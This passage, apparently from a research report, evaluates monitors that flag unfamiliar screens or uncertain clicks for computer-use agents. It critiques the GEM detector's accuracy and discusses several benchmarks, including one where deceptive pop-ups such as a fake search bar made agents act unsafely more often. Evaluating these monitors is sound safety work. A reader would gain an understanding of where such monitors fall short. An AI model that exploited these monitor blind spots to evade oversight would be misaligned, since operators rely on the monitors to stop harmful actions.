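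Output uncertainty was a weak signal on every platform. Wu and colleagues say this is because the agent produces the same few kinds of action for familiar and unfamiliar screens. When they plotted the output embeddings for AITZ and one of the other phone datasets, most of the points overlapped.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of family. Wu and colleagues tested all 28 layers of the model. On most datasets, AUROC rose with depth, then fell, and rose again in the last two layers. The ninth layer was best on four of the eight datasets. The researchers suggest that early layers hold general visual and textual features, later ones specialise in the task, and the ninth may best balance the two.

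To use the best-layer detector, an operator needs examples labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, because Wu and colleagues chose the layer by comparing AUROCs on a validation set of such examples. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual materials, describes probes trained with such labels as "diagnostic ceilings, not deployable detectors". The best-layer detector depends less on labels because it uses them only to choose a layer, but a layer chosen using one kind of unfamiliar screen may not work well for another.

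GEM needs no unfamiliar examples to fit its bands. The next table compares its accuracy with that of the best existing detector on each dataset. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Best existing detector | GEM | A detector that never raises an alarm | Unfamiliar samples that GEM flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
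| AndroidControl (phone) | 78.2% | 99.4% | 36% | 99% |
| OS-Kairos (phone) | 77.4% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Meta-GUI (phone) | 76.6% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile | 65.5% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Omniact-Desktop | 91.2% | 89.5% | 76% | 56% |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop | 46.5% | 96.9% | 93% | 52% |
| Omniact-Web | 86.0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ScreenSpot-Web | 74.8% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

GEM was on average 23.7 percentage points more accurate than the best existing detector. It added only 0.18 hours (4.9%) to the 3.63 hours of training and 0.05 seconds (6.5%) to the 0.77 seconds it took to test a sample.

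### What the accuracy figures hide

Accuracy overstates GEM's performance on desktop screens. On ScreenSpot-Desktop, GEM was 96.9% accurate but accepted almost half of the unfamiliar screens.

Every row uses the same familiar samples and the same GEM bands. GEM made no errors on five datasets, so it can't have raised false alarms on familiar samples in any row, except perhaps a few hidden by rounding. All its errors must therefore be unfamiliar samples that it accepted. On Omniact-Desktop, its precision was 87.89%, so for every 100 familiar samples it also accepted $100/0.8789 - 100 \approx 13.78$ unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy was 89.53%, so these errors made up 10.47% of all samples. That gives about 131.6 samples in total, of which 31.6 were unfamiliar, so GEM accepted 44% of the unfamiliar samples.

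Accuracy, shown in the fourth column, means little when unfamiliar samples are scarce. The ScreenSpot-Desktop test had only about seven unfamiliar samples for every 100 familiar ones, so a detector that labeled every sample familiar would be right about 93% of the time. On five of the eight datasets, such a detector would be more accurate than the best existing one. The 23.7-point gain therefore comes partly from how Wu and colleagues set the other detectors' thresholds. They used the Youden index, which weights the two error rates equally regardless of class size. This is a sensible way to catch rare cases, but it lowers accuracy when almost all the samples are familiar.

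*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a chemistry paper, also warns that in its own evaluation, precision and accuracy at a fixed threshold would change if unfamiliar cases were rarer, but AUROC wouldn't. If 1% of an agent's screens were unfamiliar and GEM accepted 44% of them, along with every familiar screen, its accuracy would be 99.56%. AUROC would avoid this problem, but Wu and colleagues don't report it for GEM, which gives only a yes or no. They could have calculated it by using GEM's fitted density, $p(d)$, as a score.

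Precision and recall in the main results aren't comparable between detectors either, because the detectors don't all use the same positive class. GEM's figures fit only if familiar samples are positive, and the best-layer detector's fit only if unfamiliar samples are. Top-k confidence and output entropy have the same accuracy on every dataset. On AndroidControl, swapping the positive class turns one's precision and recall into the other's, so the two detectors apparently made identical decisions. The same swap may explain why they have equal AUROCs but different FPR95 values in the first table.

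### Does GEM recognise apps or datasets?

These tests count any sample from another dataset as "unfamiliar", a common convention in research on image classifiers. For example, *GEM-FI* (2026), an unrelated method with a similar name, treats images from the CIFAR-10 dataset as familiar and those from SVHN as unfamiliar. The convention makes tests easy to build, but two datasets can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with their subject.

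AITZ differs from the other phone datasets in more than its apps. The screenshots may differ in size, source device and compression. OS-Kairos covers Chinese as well as English apps. Meta-GUI's instructions come from dialogues, and ScreenSpot's come from expert annotations of single screens. Any of these differences could shift the embeddings. For example, Qwen2-VL divides larger images into more patches, so image size alone might shift them.

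Two of GEM's results suggest that it responds largely to such differences, although neither proves it. First, it flagged about 99% of the samples from AndroidControl. AndroidControl and AITZ probably share some popular apps, as well as Android's own settings and home screens. If they do, GEM flagged many screens from apps in its training data, most of which a detector of new apps should accept.

The second is its performance on desktop screens. GEM flagged nearly all the phone samples but only a little over half of the desktop ones, even though a desktop window should be less familiar than another phone app to a model fine-tuned only on phone screens. GEM's distance therefore doesn't simply increase with how different the interface is.

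Wu and colleagues put the two cases in separate categories. Their phone datasets represent "extrapolation", in which an agent meets something new, such as a recently installed app. Their desktop and web datasets represent "internalization", in which an agent built for one environment wrongly assumes it has abilities it lacks. But testing a phone agent on a desktop screenshot doesn't closely match the second case. A more typical example would be a car's voice assistant that tries to open a sunroof in a car without one. The screen would be familiar, and only the instruction would be out of place.

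### Distance without direction

GEM reduces each embedding to its distance from the centroid, which discards its direction. For example, if embeddings had only two coordinates and the centroid were at (0, 0), some training screens might lie near (50, 0), with others elsewhere balancing them out. A new screen at (0, 50) would be about 71 units from that group and might have no training screen near it. But its distance from the centroid would be 50, so it would fall within the band from 46 to 54. The desktop screens that GEM accepted may be cases of this kind.

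With thousands of coordinates, the distance mostly reflects the overall size of the embedding's deviation. Suppose an embedding has 3,600 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its distance from the centroid is about $\sqrt{3600} = 60$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and GEM's band runs from about 58 to 62. If the coordinates in another dataset have a standard deviation of 1.1, the distances cluster around 66 and GEM flags practically all of them. If a new dataset has the usual amount of variation but a completely different pattern, the distances stay near 60 and GEM accepts it. Coordinates in real models aren't independent, so the numbers would differ, but the example shows how a small, uniform difference between datasets could produce perfect scores.

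A later benchmark supports the concern about scale. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, applied 27 uncertainty methods to four open models on four datasets of click instructions. One method was the Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of correct clicks. Another was its relative version, which subtracts the distance from a broader background set:

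$$M_{\text{rel}}(h) = M_{\text{correct}}(h) - M_{\text{background}}(h)$$

If an embedding is far from everything because all its numbers are large, both terms grow and the effect partly cancels. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset that Kumar and colleagues tested, the plain distance had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.58, and the relative distance had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86. They measured how well these distances separate wrong clicks from correct ones, rather than unfamiliar screens from familiar ones, and they fitted and tested each detector on the same dataset. Their result still shows that a plain distance can be almost useless in a layer that contains a useful signal.

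Within AITZ, Wu and colleagues found that the agent's actions tended to be right more often the farther a sample lay from GEM's centroid, apart from a slight dip at middle distances. They suggest that the model can learn outlying samples more easily because it is less likely to confuse them with others. An operator who treated greater distance as greater risk would therefore pause the agent on the familiar screens it handles best. GEM partly avoids this mistake because it accepts any distance within a band, even a large distance.

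### When the model has learned from other data

GEM's reference set is the data used for fine-tuning, but a model may have learned from many other screens before that. Wu and colleagues fitted GEM with nine models or encoders, four of which are shown in the table. For comparison, the table also gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm, again calculated from their figures.

| Model | Phone | Desktop | Web |
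|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.5% | 87.6% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 97.9% | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 33.1% | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| BLIP with BERT | 30.0% | 77.8% | 88.4% |
| No alarms at all | 29% | 72% | 83% |

GEM hardly worked with OS-Atlas, a model built for operating interfaces. GEM's accuracy on phones was 33.1%, which means it flagged only about 6% of the unfamiliar samples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to OS-Atlas's earlier training, which included most of the phone datasets and also adjusted the model's visual encoder.

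If those screens were already familiar to OS-Atlas, GEM was correct to accept them and the labels calling them unfamiliar were wrong. This explanation is encouraging in one respect, because GEM would then be measuring what is familiar to the model itself, as a detector should. But the test labels would also be wrong for any other model whose earlier training included the test data.

Other results in the same comparison make the explanation less convincing. GEM with OS-Atlas also accepted almost all the desktop and web samples, which exposure to phone datasets doesn't explain, though OS-Atlas may have learned from desktop and web screens too. GEM worked well with UI-TARS, another model built for operating interfaces, even though Wu and colleagues list UI-TARS among the agents with diverse training data. BLIP with BERT, which combines a general image model with a text model, did about as badly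 as OS-Atlas on phones, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to coarse visual features. So if a detector accepts a screen, the screen may be familiar to the model, or the model's encoder may be too coarse to capture what is new.

Small differences between encoders can also matter. GEM scored 98.6% on phones with Qwen2-VL-2B but 93.8% with the newer and larger Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer encoder, which first processes the image in separate windows. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the same newer family, had the highest phone score of all nine, at 99.8%. An operator who switches to a new model would have to retest the detector, even if both models come from the same developer.

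### Sending flagged steps to a larger model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether GEM's flags could improve an agent's results. They mixed test samples from AITZ and OS-Kairos and passed each sample that GEM flagged to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024. The share of correct steps rose from 49.38% to 58.78%. It rose from 45.14% to 55.40% for clicks and from 44.59% to 52.59% for typing, but stayed at 63.11% for scrolling.

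The improvement doesn't show how much GEM contributed, because the paper doesn't test sending the same number of steps to GPT-4o at random, or sending all of them. The paper also doesn't report the share of steps that GEM flagged. If GEM flagged 20%, and on these steps the small model was right 25% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, the gain would match the reported 9.4 points. In that case, if GPT-4o was also right 72% of the time on the other steps, sending a random 20% would have gained 4.5 points, about half as much. If GPT-4o was right only 50% of the time on the other steps, random selection would have gained 1 point, and nearly all of the improvement would be due to GEM.

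The choice of datasets makes the result even harder to apply elsewhere. GEM separated AITZ from OS-Kairos perfectly in the main experiment, so it presumably sent every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o and no AITZ step. A rule based only on the dataset's name would have produced the same split. In real use, the agent would meet old and new apps on the same phone, in screenshots of the same size, so it would have no such shortcut for telling them apart.

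### A fairer test with one dataset

Researchers could remove most of these differences by keeping some apps out of the training data of a single dataset. AndroidControl, with its separate test tasks in unseen apps, is suitable. The test could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model and fit the detector on AndroidControl's training tasks.
2. Compute scores for new screens from the training apps and for screens from the unseen apps, all at the same image size.
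3. Report AUROC, and FPR95 with the unfamiliar screens as the positive class.
4. Repeat with different groups of apps left out, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones.
5. Compare the detector with a trivial one that uses only simple properties, such as average brightness and the length of the instruction.

*VeriOS* (2025) uses a similar rotation to test an agent trained to ask the user for help in untrustworthy situations. The rotation removes one type of situation at a time from the training data.

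A second check would use screens of the same apps from two datasets. If GEM accepts the training apps in AndroidControl but flags them in AITZ, it is detecting the dataset. If it accepts them in both and flags the unseen apps in both, the evidence that it detects unfamiliar apps would be much stronger.

Qwen2-VL's earlier training may have included the left-out apps, so researchers could add programs written after the model's release, such as those in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. If such a program has an ordinary design, though, flagging it as new would be correct but of little use.

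Researchers could also test whether the detector catches small changes, which whole-screen comparisons easily miss. They could swap two icons on a screen that the detector accepts, then compute the distance again. If the distance hardly changed, the detector might still flag a new program but would miss a small, dangerous change in a known one.

This requires little new work because Wu and colleagues have published their code. No independent replication of GEM seems to have appeared by October 2026, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. The benchmark by Kumar and colleagues is the closest later work, but it uses other distance measures and tests them on wrong clicks.

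### When the training data are secret

GEM needs the model's embeddings and a sample of its training data, and someone who uses a commercial agent through an API has neither. According to Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't expose the hidden states that GEM uses as embeddings, or the token probabilities needed for top-k confidence and output entropy. They could apply only the eight methods in the benchmark that use just the model's answers. The other 13 rely on probabilities, hidden states or attention.

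Results from an open model aren't a reliable guide to a closed one. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight answer-based methods on a large open model and on each of the three commercial models. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could not make this comparison for distances, but the result gives no reason to expect that a detector tuned on Qwen's embeddings would work on Claude's.

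The firm with the archive program could still run a detector on a separate open model, using screens its agent has handled well as the reference set. This would probably add little delay, but the detector would not reflect what the agent has learned. A screen's distance from the reference set would stay the same if the provider released a new version of the agent that could handle the archive program, or one that had become worse at an old program.

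The firm would need to keep its reference set up to date. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which derives a confidence score from the digits of an agent's click coordinates, recommends monitoring each application separately and recomputing the calibration data when conditions change. Here, that would mean collecting new reference screens after every major update. Otherwise, a redesigned but harmless mail program might cause repeated false alarms.

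The companies that train the models have both the embeddings and the training data, so they could return a familiarity score with each action. But their training sets are so broad that a single centroid with a few bands might classify nearly every screen as familiar. They would probably need a finer comparison, such as the distance to the nearest training screens or the number of training examples from the same program. That number would be zero for the archive program, which would alert the agent even though the window looks like many others.

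## Does an unfamiliar interface mean the next action will be wrong?

If no training data covers the archive program, a familiarity score of zero is accurate. But the score doesn't show whether the agent is about to press the wrong icon. An interface can be unfamiliar without causing a mistake, and an agent can make mistakes in programs it knows well:

| Interface | The next action is right | The next action is wrong |
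|---|---|---|
| Familiar | In Word, the agent presses "Save" to save a letter | In Word, the agent looks for password protection under the Home tab, but the command is under Review |
| Unfamiliar | In the parish register, the agent presses a large button labelled "Add baptism" | In the archive program, the agent presses the icon with the stroke and deletes the invoices |

A perfect novelty detector flags both actions in the bottom row. It interrupts the agent at the parish register, where the agent needs no help, and misses the mistake in Word. A perfect failure detector flags only the two wrong actions.

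### Why detecting novelty is not detecting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that research on image classifiers has often pursued the wrong one of these two goals. They define a perfect monitor for each:

$$m_{\text{novelty}}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } x \notin \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}} \qquad\qquad m_{\text{error}}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } f(x) \neq \Omega(x)$$

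Here $x$ is an input, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of inputs that resemble the training data, $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. The novelty monitor depends only on the data, so it stays the same if a better model learns from the same data. The error monitor also depends on the model, so it would then have fewer inputs to flag. For an agent, $\Omega(x)$ would have to be a set, because several actions can be right on the same screen.

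The boundary of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step clearly marks where the photographs become out-of-distribution. A program that changes a little with each update poses the same problem.

They then asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They knew which images came from the training distribution, so they could simulate the detector's decisions for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, some altered versions of familiar images, and some images that an attacker had manipulated. Even with new kinds of object, the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the network also misclassified some familiar images.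 It missed a larger share with altered and manipulated images.

An agent in a new program can still click the right button, so a novelty detector will raise some false alarms however good it is. The detector raised none with new kinds of object because a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. New programs are more like the brightened photographs, many of which the network classified correctly.

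When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks, the rankings differed, so GEM's high accuracy at separating datasets doesn't show that it would be good at catching wrong clicks. In GEM's tests, the agent's actions even tended to be right more often on screens farther from the centre of the training data.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. Models often misclassify some of their own training data, and Guérin and colleagues found 127 such errors among 50,000 training images. When they left misclassified images out of the examples that define "normal" for one monitor, it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision. This supports building an agent's reference set only from screens it has handled well.

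### When nobody can observe the error

Guérin and colleagues advise researchers to test monitors on errors "when the actual performance at the true task is easy to compute". This is easy for image classifiers, because people have already labelled the images, but it can be very hard for an agent at work. After the agent presses an icon in the archive program, the invoices disappear from the list whether it has stored or deleted them. The firm may not find out which until an auditor asks for one.

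One argument for novelty detection is that an operator can tune the detector using only a record of the programs the agent has used. Tuning an error detector requires examples of right and wrong actions, which the operator can collect only in programs where someone has checked the results. In a program that nobody has checked, the novelty detector may therefore be the only one whose output the operator can interpret.

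This reply is sound, but it gives novelty a smaller role. A novelty flag then shows that the agent is outside the conditions under which the operator tested its error detector, not that the next action is wrong. A recent benchmark can be used to estimate how often new programs actually lead to failure.

### The same tasks in 52 apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnyAppBench, a benchmark that keeps the user's goal the same and changes only the app. It covers ten categories of Android app, such as calendars, contacts and file managers, and every app in a category gets the same ten tasks. It includes the 11 apps that AndroidWorld, an older test of phone agents, uses for these categories, plus 41 others, which makes 520 combinations of task and app.

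At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and a filtered accessibility tree, and can tap, press and hold, swipe, type, press a key or wait. At the end, a program checks the result. For example, if the task is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, the program checks that an alarm for that time exists and is on, however the agent created it. The researchers kept a combination only if a person could finish the task with the same six actions, so a failure doesn't simply mean that the app lacks the function.

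Each of the 13 agents ran three times on each combination, and every app counted equally. The main result covers the 11 "instruction-only" agents and excludes two hybrids, which use a separate model to choose coordinates.

| Agents and tasks | Success on original apps | Success on new apps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 instruction-only agents, all tasks | 38.7% | 27.3% | −11.4 |
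| All 13 agents, all tasks | 43.6% | 31.4% | −12.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, AndroidWorld's tasks | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 |
| GPT-5.1, AndroidWorld's tasks | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AndroidWorld's tasks | 20.7% | 17.7% | −3.0 |

Every agent did worse on the new apps. On AndroidWorld's tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost the most percentage points, but some weaker agents lost a larger share of their successes. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, lost almost half, falling from 53.9% to 28.6%, while Gemini lost just over a third. Practice on particular tasks doesn't explain the drop, though practice in the original apps might. Developers had tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld's tasks, which could have inflated their scores on the original apps, but the drop was almost the same for the 52 tasks Tran and colleagues added (13.8 points) as for AndroidWorld's own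 (13.3 points).

### Some new apps are easier than the originals

The average drop hides large differences between apps. For a single agent, success rates on the new apps typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points, about two or three times the average gap between original and new apps. The next table averages the results of all 13 agents over the ten tasks in each app.

| Category | Original app | Easiest new app | Hardest new app |
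|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Google Contacts, 70% | Simple Contacts Pro SE, 49% | Connect You, 14% |
| Calendar | Simple Calendar Pro, 32% | Fossify Calendar, 37% | Calendar, 11% |
| File manager | Material Files, 48% | Fossify File Manager, 57% | Total Commander, 32% |
| Maps | OsmAnd, 33% | Organic Maps, 38% | CoMaps, 34% |

Agents did better in some new apps than in the original. In the maps category, they did at least as well in both new apps as in the original, but in contacts, they succeeded five times as often in Google Contacts as in Connect You.

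With only 11 original apps, a single app can noticeably shift the result. The paper's results table marks Google Clock as the original clock app, but its inventory lists an app called Clock. This may only be a naming mistake. If it isn't, replacing Google Clock with Clock would lower the original apps' average by almost four points, because the agents completed 83% of the tasks in Google Clock and 42% in Clock.

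Tran and colleagues described each candidate app by six interface properties: how deep its menus go, how standard its widgets are, how crowded its home screen is, how it names things, which gestures it uses and how many main screens it has. An operator could compute an unfamiliarity signal from properties like these, but the researchers used them only to select a varied set of apps and did not report how they relate to success rates. Checking this would take little extra work. However, with only 52 apps, a property's correlation with success would have to reach about 0.27 to be distinguishable from chance, and the analysis would also need to allow for differences between the ten categories.

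The researchers tested whether agents fail in new apps because they don't know which steps a task requires. Gemini-3.1-Pro read each instruction without seeing the app and wrote a short list of sub-goals that would apply in any app of that kind. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the lists.

| Categories | Success without sub-goals | Success with sub-goals | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
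| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clock | 37.8% | 40.9% | 2,285 |
| Tasks, notes, finance, music, calendar | 18.3% | 14.8% | 2,880 |

Over all 5,165 pairs, the agents gained 402 successes and lost 431, a net loss of about half a percentage point. In the first group of categories, the gap between original and new apps widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though this change could be chance. The agents evidently don't lack a general plan, but they may need to know where each control is in the particular app, which the list couldn't provide.

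Labels for the failed runs are too unreliable to confirm this explanation. Two models classified the same failures by type, such as planning errors or errors in finding the right control, and agreed on only 25.9% of them. One classified most failures as planning errors, while the other classified most as errors in finding controls and carrying out actions.

### What a perfect new-app detector would catch

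The success rates limit how well novelty could predict failure. A perfect novelty detector would flag every episode in a new app and none in an original app. With 100 episodes of each kind, the 11 agents would fail, on average, in 72.7 of the flagged episodes and 61.3 of the unflagged ones.

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{72.7}{61.3 + 72.7} \approx 0.54 \qquad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{27.3}{38.7 + 27.3} \approx 0.41$$

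For a yes-or-no flag, with ties counted as half, the AUROC for predicting failure is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{failure}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{success})}{2} \approx 0.56.$$

The detector correctly identifies whether each app is new, but it predicts failure only slightly better than chance. It misses 46% of the failures and interrupts 41% of the runs that would have succeeded.

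The same calculation gives very different results for other agents and apps:

| Episodes compared | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 agents, original and new apps | 54% | 41% | 0.56 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, original and new apps, AndroidWorld's tasks | 72% | 39% | 0.66 |
| 13 agents, Google Contacts and Connect You (new) | 74% | 17% | 0.79 |
| 13 agents, Material Files and Fossify File Manager (new) | 45% | 54% | 0.45 |

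A weak agent fails so often in the original apps that a new app can't raise its failure rate much. Gemini, in the second row, failed 18.9% of the time in the original apps and 47.9% in the new ones, so a flag for a new app meant more than twice the risk of failure. If later agents become reliable in well-known apps faster than in obscure ones, novelty will become a better predictor of failure.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

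- **"Original" stands for "familiar".** An original app is one that AndroidWorld uses, which doesn't guarantee that a model learned from it, and a model may know some of the "new" apps well. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of most of these agents are unknown. If the labels are often wrong, the gap between truly familiar and truly unfamiliar apps could be wider than 11.4 points.
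- **Half of the episodes are in new apps.** If only a tenth were, the detector would flag 12% of failures and 7% of successes, and its AUROC would be 0.52.
- **The detector gives only a yes or no.** A graded score could do better if it were higher for hard new apps such as Connect You than for easy ones such as Fossify File Manager.
- **The outcome is a whole episode.** A failed episode can contain many correct actions.

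Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step has the same chance of being right, and one error ruins the task. To match the benchmark's success rates of 38.7% in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, an agent would have to get about 91% ($0.387^{1/10}$) and 88% ($0.273^{1/10}$) of its steps right, respectively. The detector's AUROC for wrong steps would be about 0.54. Real agents recover from some errors and make others in clusters, so the true figures will differ. But on this rough estimate, an agent's next action in a new app is still likely to be right.

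### A newer release can be easier to use

Software updates offer another test, because a new release differs from what a model may have learned about the old one. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Deskif-Bench, their set of 255 tasks in six desktop programs. Both models attempted the same tasks in four releases of each program. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts produced the right file.

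In all 12 combinations of model and program, the model succeeded more often on the newest release than on the oldest. In QGIS, a program for making maps, Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek's from 41% to 69%. An alarm that treated the newest release as unfamiliar and the oldest as familiar would have predicted failure in QGIS worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.34 for Haiku.

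One QGIS task shows how an update can help an agent. The agent had to colour countries by economic output, in bands of equal width. In version 3.10, it had to work out eleven bands and build the map with a long series of poorly documented commands, and it failed after 33 turns. Version 3.44 has a command that creates all the bands from a single width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns. Wu, Tao and Guo attribute such gains partly to commands that are easier to find and closer to what users want to do.

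An update probably hurts performance most when an agent follows an old routine without checking it. In the earlier finding, agents did worse on new versions of phone apps when they relied on old step sequences that no longer worked. The agents in Deskif-Bench looked up the available commands as they went, so the two results may not conflict.

Deskif-Bench has two limits as evidence here. Its agents used each program's developer commands and never saw the screen, so it doesn't test new icons or layouts. Also, a newer release isn't necessarily less familiar to a recent model, whose training data may include plenty about it.

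### The changes that look strangest do the least harm

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with and without 42 types of everyday disturbance, such as pop-ups, enlarged text and incoming calls. A task again counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded.

All seven agents completed fewer tasks with noise. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%, but the highest figure comes from AppAgent, a phone agent that went from 14 completed tasks to three. The type of noise also mattered:

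| Noise | What it changes | Relative drop in completed tasks | Action difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | How the screen looks | 16.0% | 1.15 |
| Behavioural | How controls respond | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Temporal | When things appear or interrupt | 35.3% | 1.06 |

The last column gives the number of steps that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the noisy run into the clean one, divided by the length of the clean run. Visual noise changed the agents' actions the most but reduced task completion the least. Similarly, in *GUI-Perturbed*, new page styles changed many individual clicks but barely lowered average accuracy.

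This pattern is discouraging for a detector that compares screenshots. Such a detector would probably react most strongly to visual noise, the least harmful kind, and might not react at all to a page that loads late. The comparison is rough, though, because the severity of the noise also differs between categories. Each run was also limited to ten steps, so dismissing an interruption could use up steps that the agent needed for the task.

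Noise was more strongly linked to unsafe actions than to failed tasks. Claude's computer-use agent acted safely in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of noisy ones. With equal numbers of both, a perfect noise detector would flag 94% of its unsafe runs and 44% of its safe ones, an AUROC of 0.75. The same detector would identify WebVoyager's failed tasks with an AUROC of only 0.59, even though WebVoyager had the largest proportional drop in task success of the web agents. However, Claude's agent had the largest fall in safety of the five desktop and web agents, and most of the others changed much less. Some of the noise was also designed to deceive, such as a fake search bar, so an ordinary new program might not have the same effect. Still, a novelty signal might be more useful for preventing harm than the task success figures suggest.

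### Predicting errors from scattered clicks

An operator can also try to predict errors directly. *SafeGround* asks a model for the same click ten times, with some randomness, and measures how widely the answers scatter. It groups the clicks into regions and gives each region $i$ a share $\hat p_i$ of the total score. It then combines three measures:

$$U = 0.6\Big(1 - \sum_i \hat p_i^2\Big) + 0.2\,U_{\text{entropy}} + 0.2\,U_{\text{top two}}$$

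The first term is low when one region dominates. The second is the entropy of the shares, scaled between 0 and 1. The third is high when the two leading regions are nearly tied.

Suppose six of ten clicks land on the archive program's storage icon and four on the delete icon. If each region's score equals its share of the clicks, the three measures are 0.48, 0.97 and 0.67, and $U$ is about 0.62. If all ten clicks land on the delete icon, $U$ is only 0.02. The signal therefore detects an agent whose clicks are split between icons, but not one that consistently clicks the wrong icon.

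On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of professional desktop screenshots, $U$ separated wrong clicks from right ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 for six models. On the four models that provide word probabilities, it did better than a score based on those probabilities. All six AUROCs are above the perfect new-app detector's 0.56, but they aren't directly comparable with it because they are for single clicks, while the 0.56 is for whole episodes by different agents.

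*SafeGround* also uses $U$ to decide which clicks the agent should carry out. The operator sets the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those carried out, and the method uses clicks with known outcomes to find a threshold that keeps the share below that limit with 95% confidence. For the model Holo1.5-7B, a limit of 34% was feasible. Passing the uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro then raised accuracy from 52.4% to 58.7%, compared with 53.3% when Gemini handled every click. For GTA1-7B, no threshold met any of the limits below 46% in the main comparison. An error rate of one in three is far too high for a toolbar with a delete button, though most everyday software is easier than this benchmark.

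The guarantee holds only if future clicks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The two sets were similar in the experiments because the researchers split one benchmark at random. A firm that set its threshold using mail and spreadsheet programs could not rely on the guarantee in the archive program.

### Would the two signals work better together?

A novelty signal could make up for this weakness by showing when the threshold no longer applies. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose a similar division of labour for aircraft. They distinguish three complementary kinds of monitor and apply the scheme to software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. An operator could adapt the scheme to computer-use agents:

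| Monitor | What it checks on an aircraft | A possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether the system is in conditions its designers intended, such as permitted weather | Whether the program is on the operator's list of approved software |
| Novelty | Whether the image differs from the training data | Whether the screen is far from known screens |
| Model behaviour | Whether the model's internal state or output suggests an error | Whether repeated clicks scatter |

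For the archive program, the first two monitors could raise an alarm even if all ten sampled clicks landed on the delete icon.

*SafeGround* doesn't test such a combination, since it uses no novelty signal, and AnyAppBench includes no error signal. Its success rates do allow an estimate of what novelty might add. The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success:

$$\frac{0.727 / 0.273}{0.613 / 0.387} \approx 1.7$$

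For the same error score, the odds of failure are about 1.7 times as high in new apps. A score that corresponds to a 10% risk of failure in an original app would correspond to about 16% in a new one, and a score that corresponds to 50% would correspond to about 63%. Here the novelty flag adjusts the error score instead of replacing it.

The estimate assumes that error scores for failed runs are the same in new apps as in familiar ones, and likewise for successful runs. But models may be more confidently wrong in new apps, in which case the flag should get more weight. Or their clicks may scatter enough in new apps that the error score already reflects most of the extra risk, in which case the flag should get less weight.

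Researchers could test this by applying SafeGround's sampling to clicks in AnyAppBench's 52 apps and labelling each click as right or wrong. They would then compare how often clicks with the same uncertainty score are wrong in original and new apps. If clicks in new apps were wrong more often, an agent should use a stricter threshold there. If the error rates were equal, a novelty flag would add interruptions without improving the predictions.

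## Can a warning change what the agent does before it acts?

A novelty flag or an uncertainty score can prevent a mistake only if the model or the software that runs the agent responds before the click. The model might slow down by itself when a screen looks strange. If it doesn't, the software has to hold the click back.

### Do agents stop on their own?

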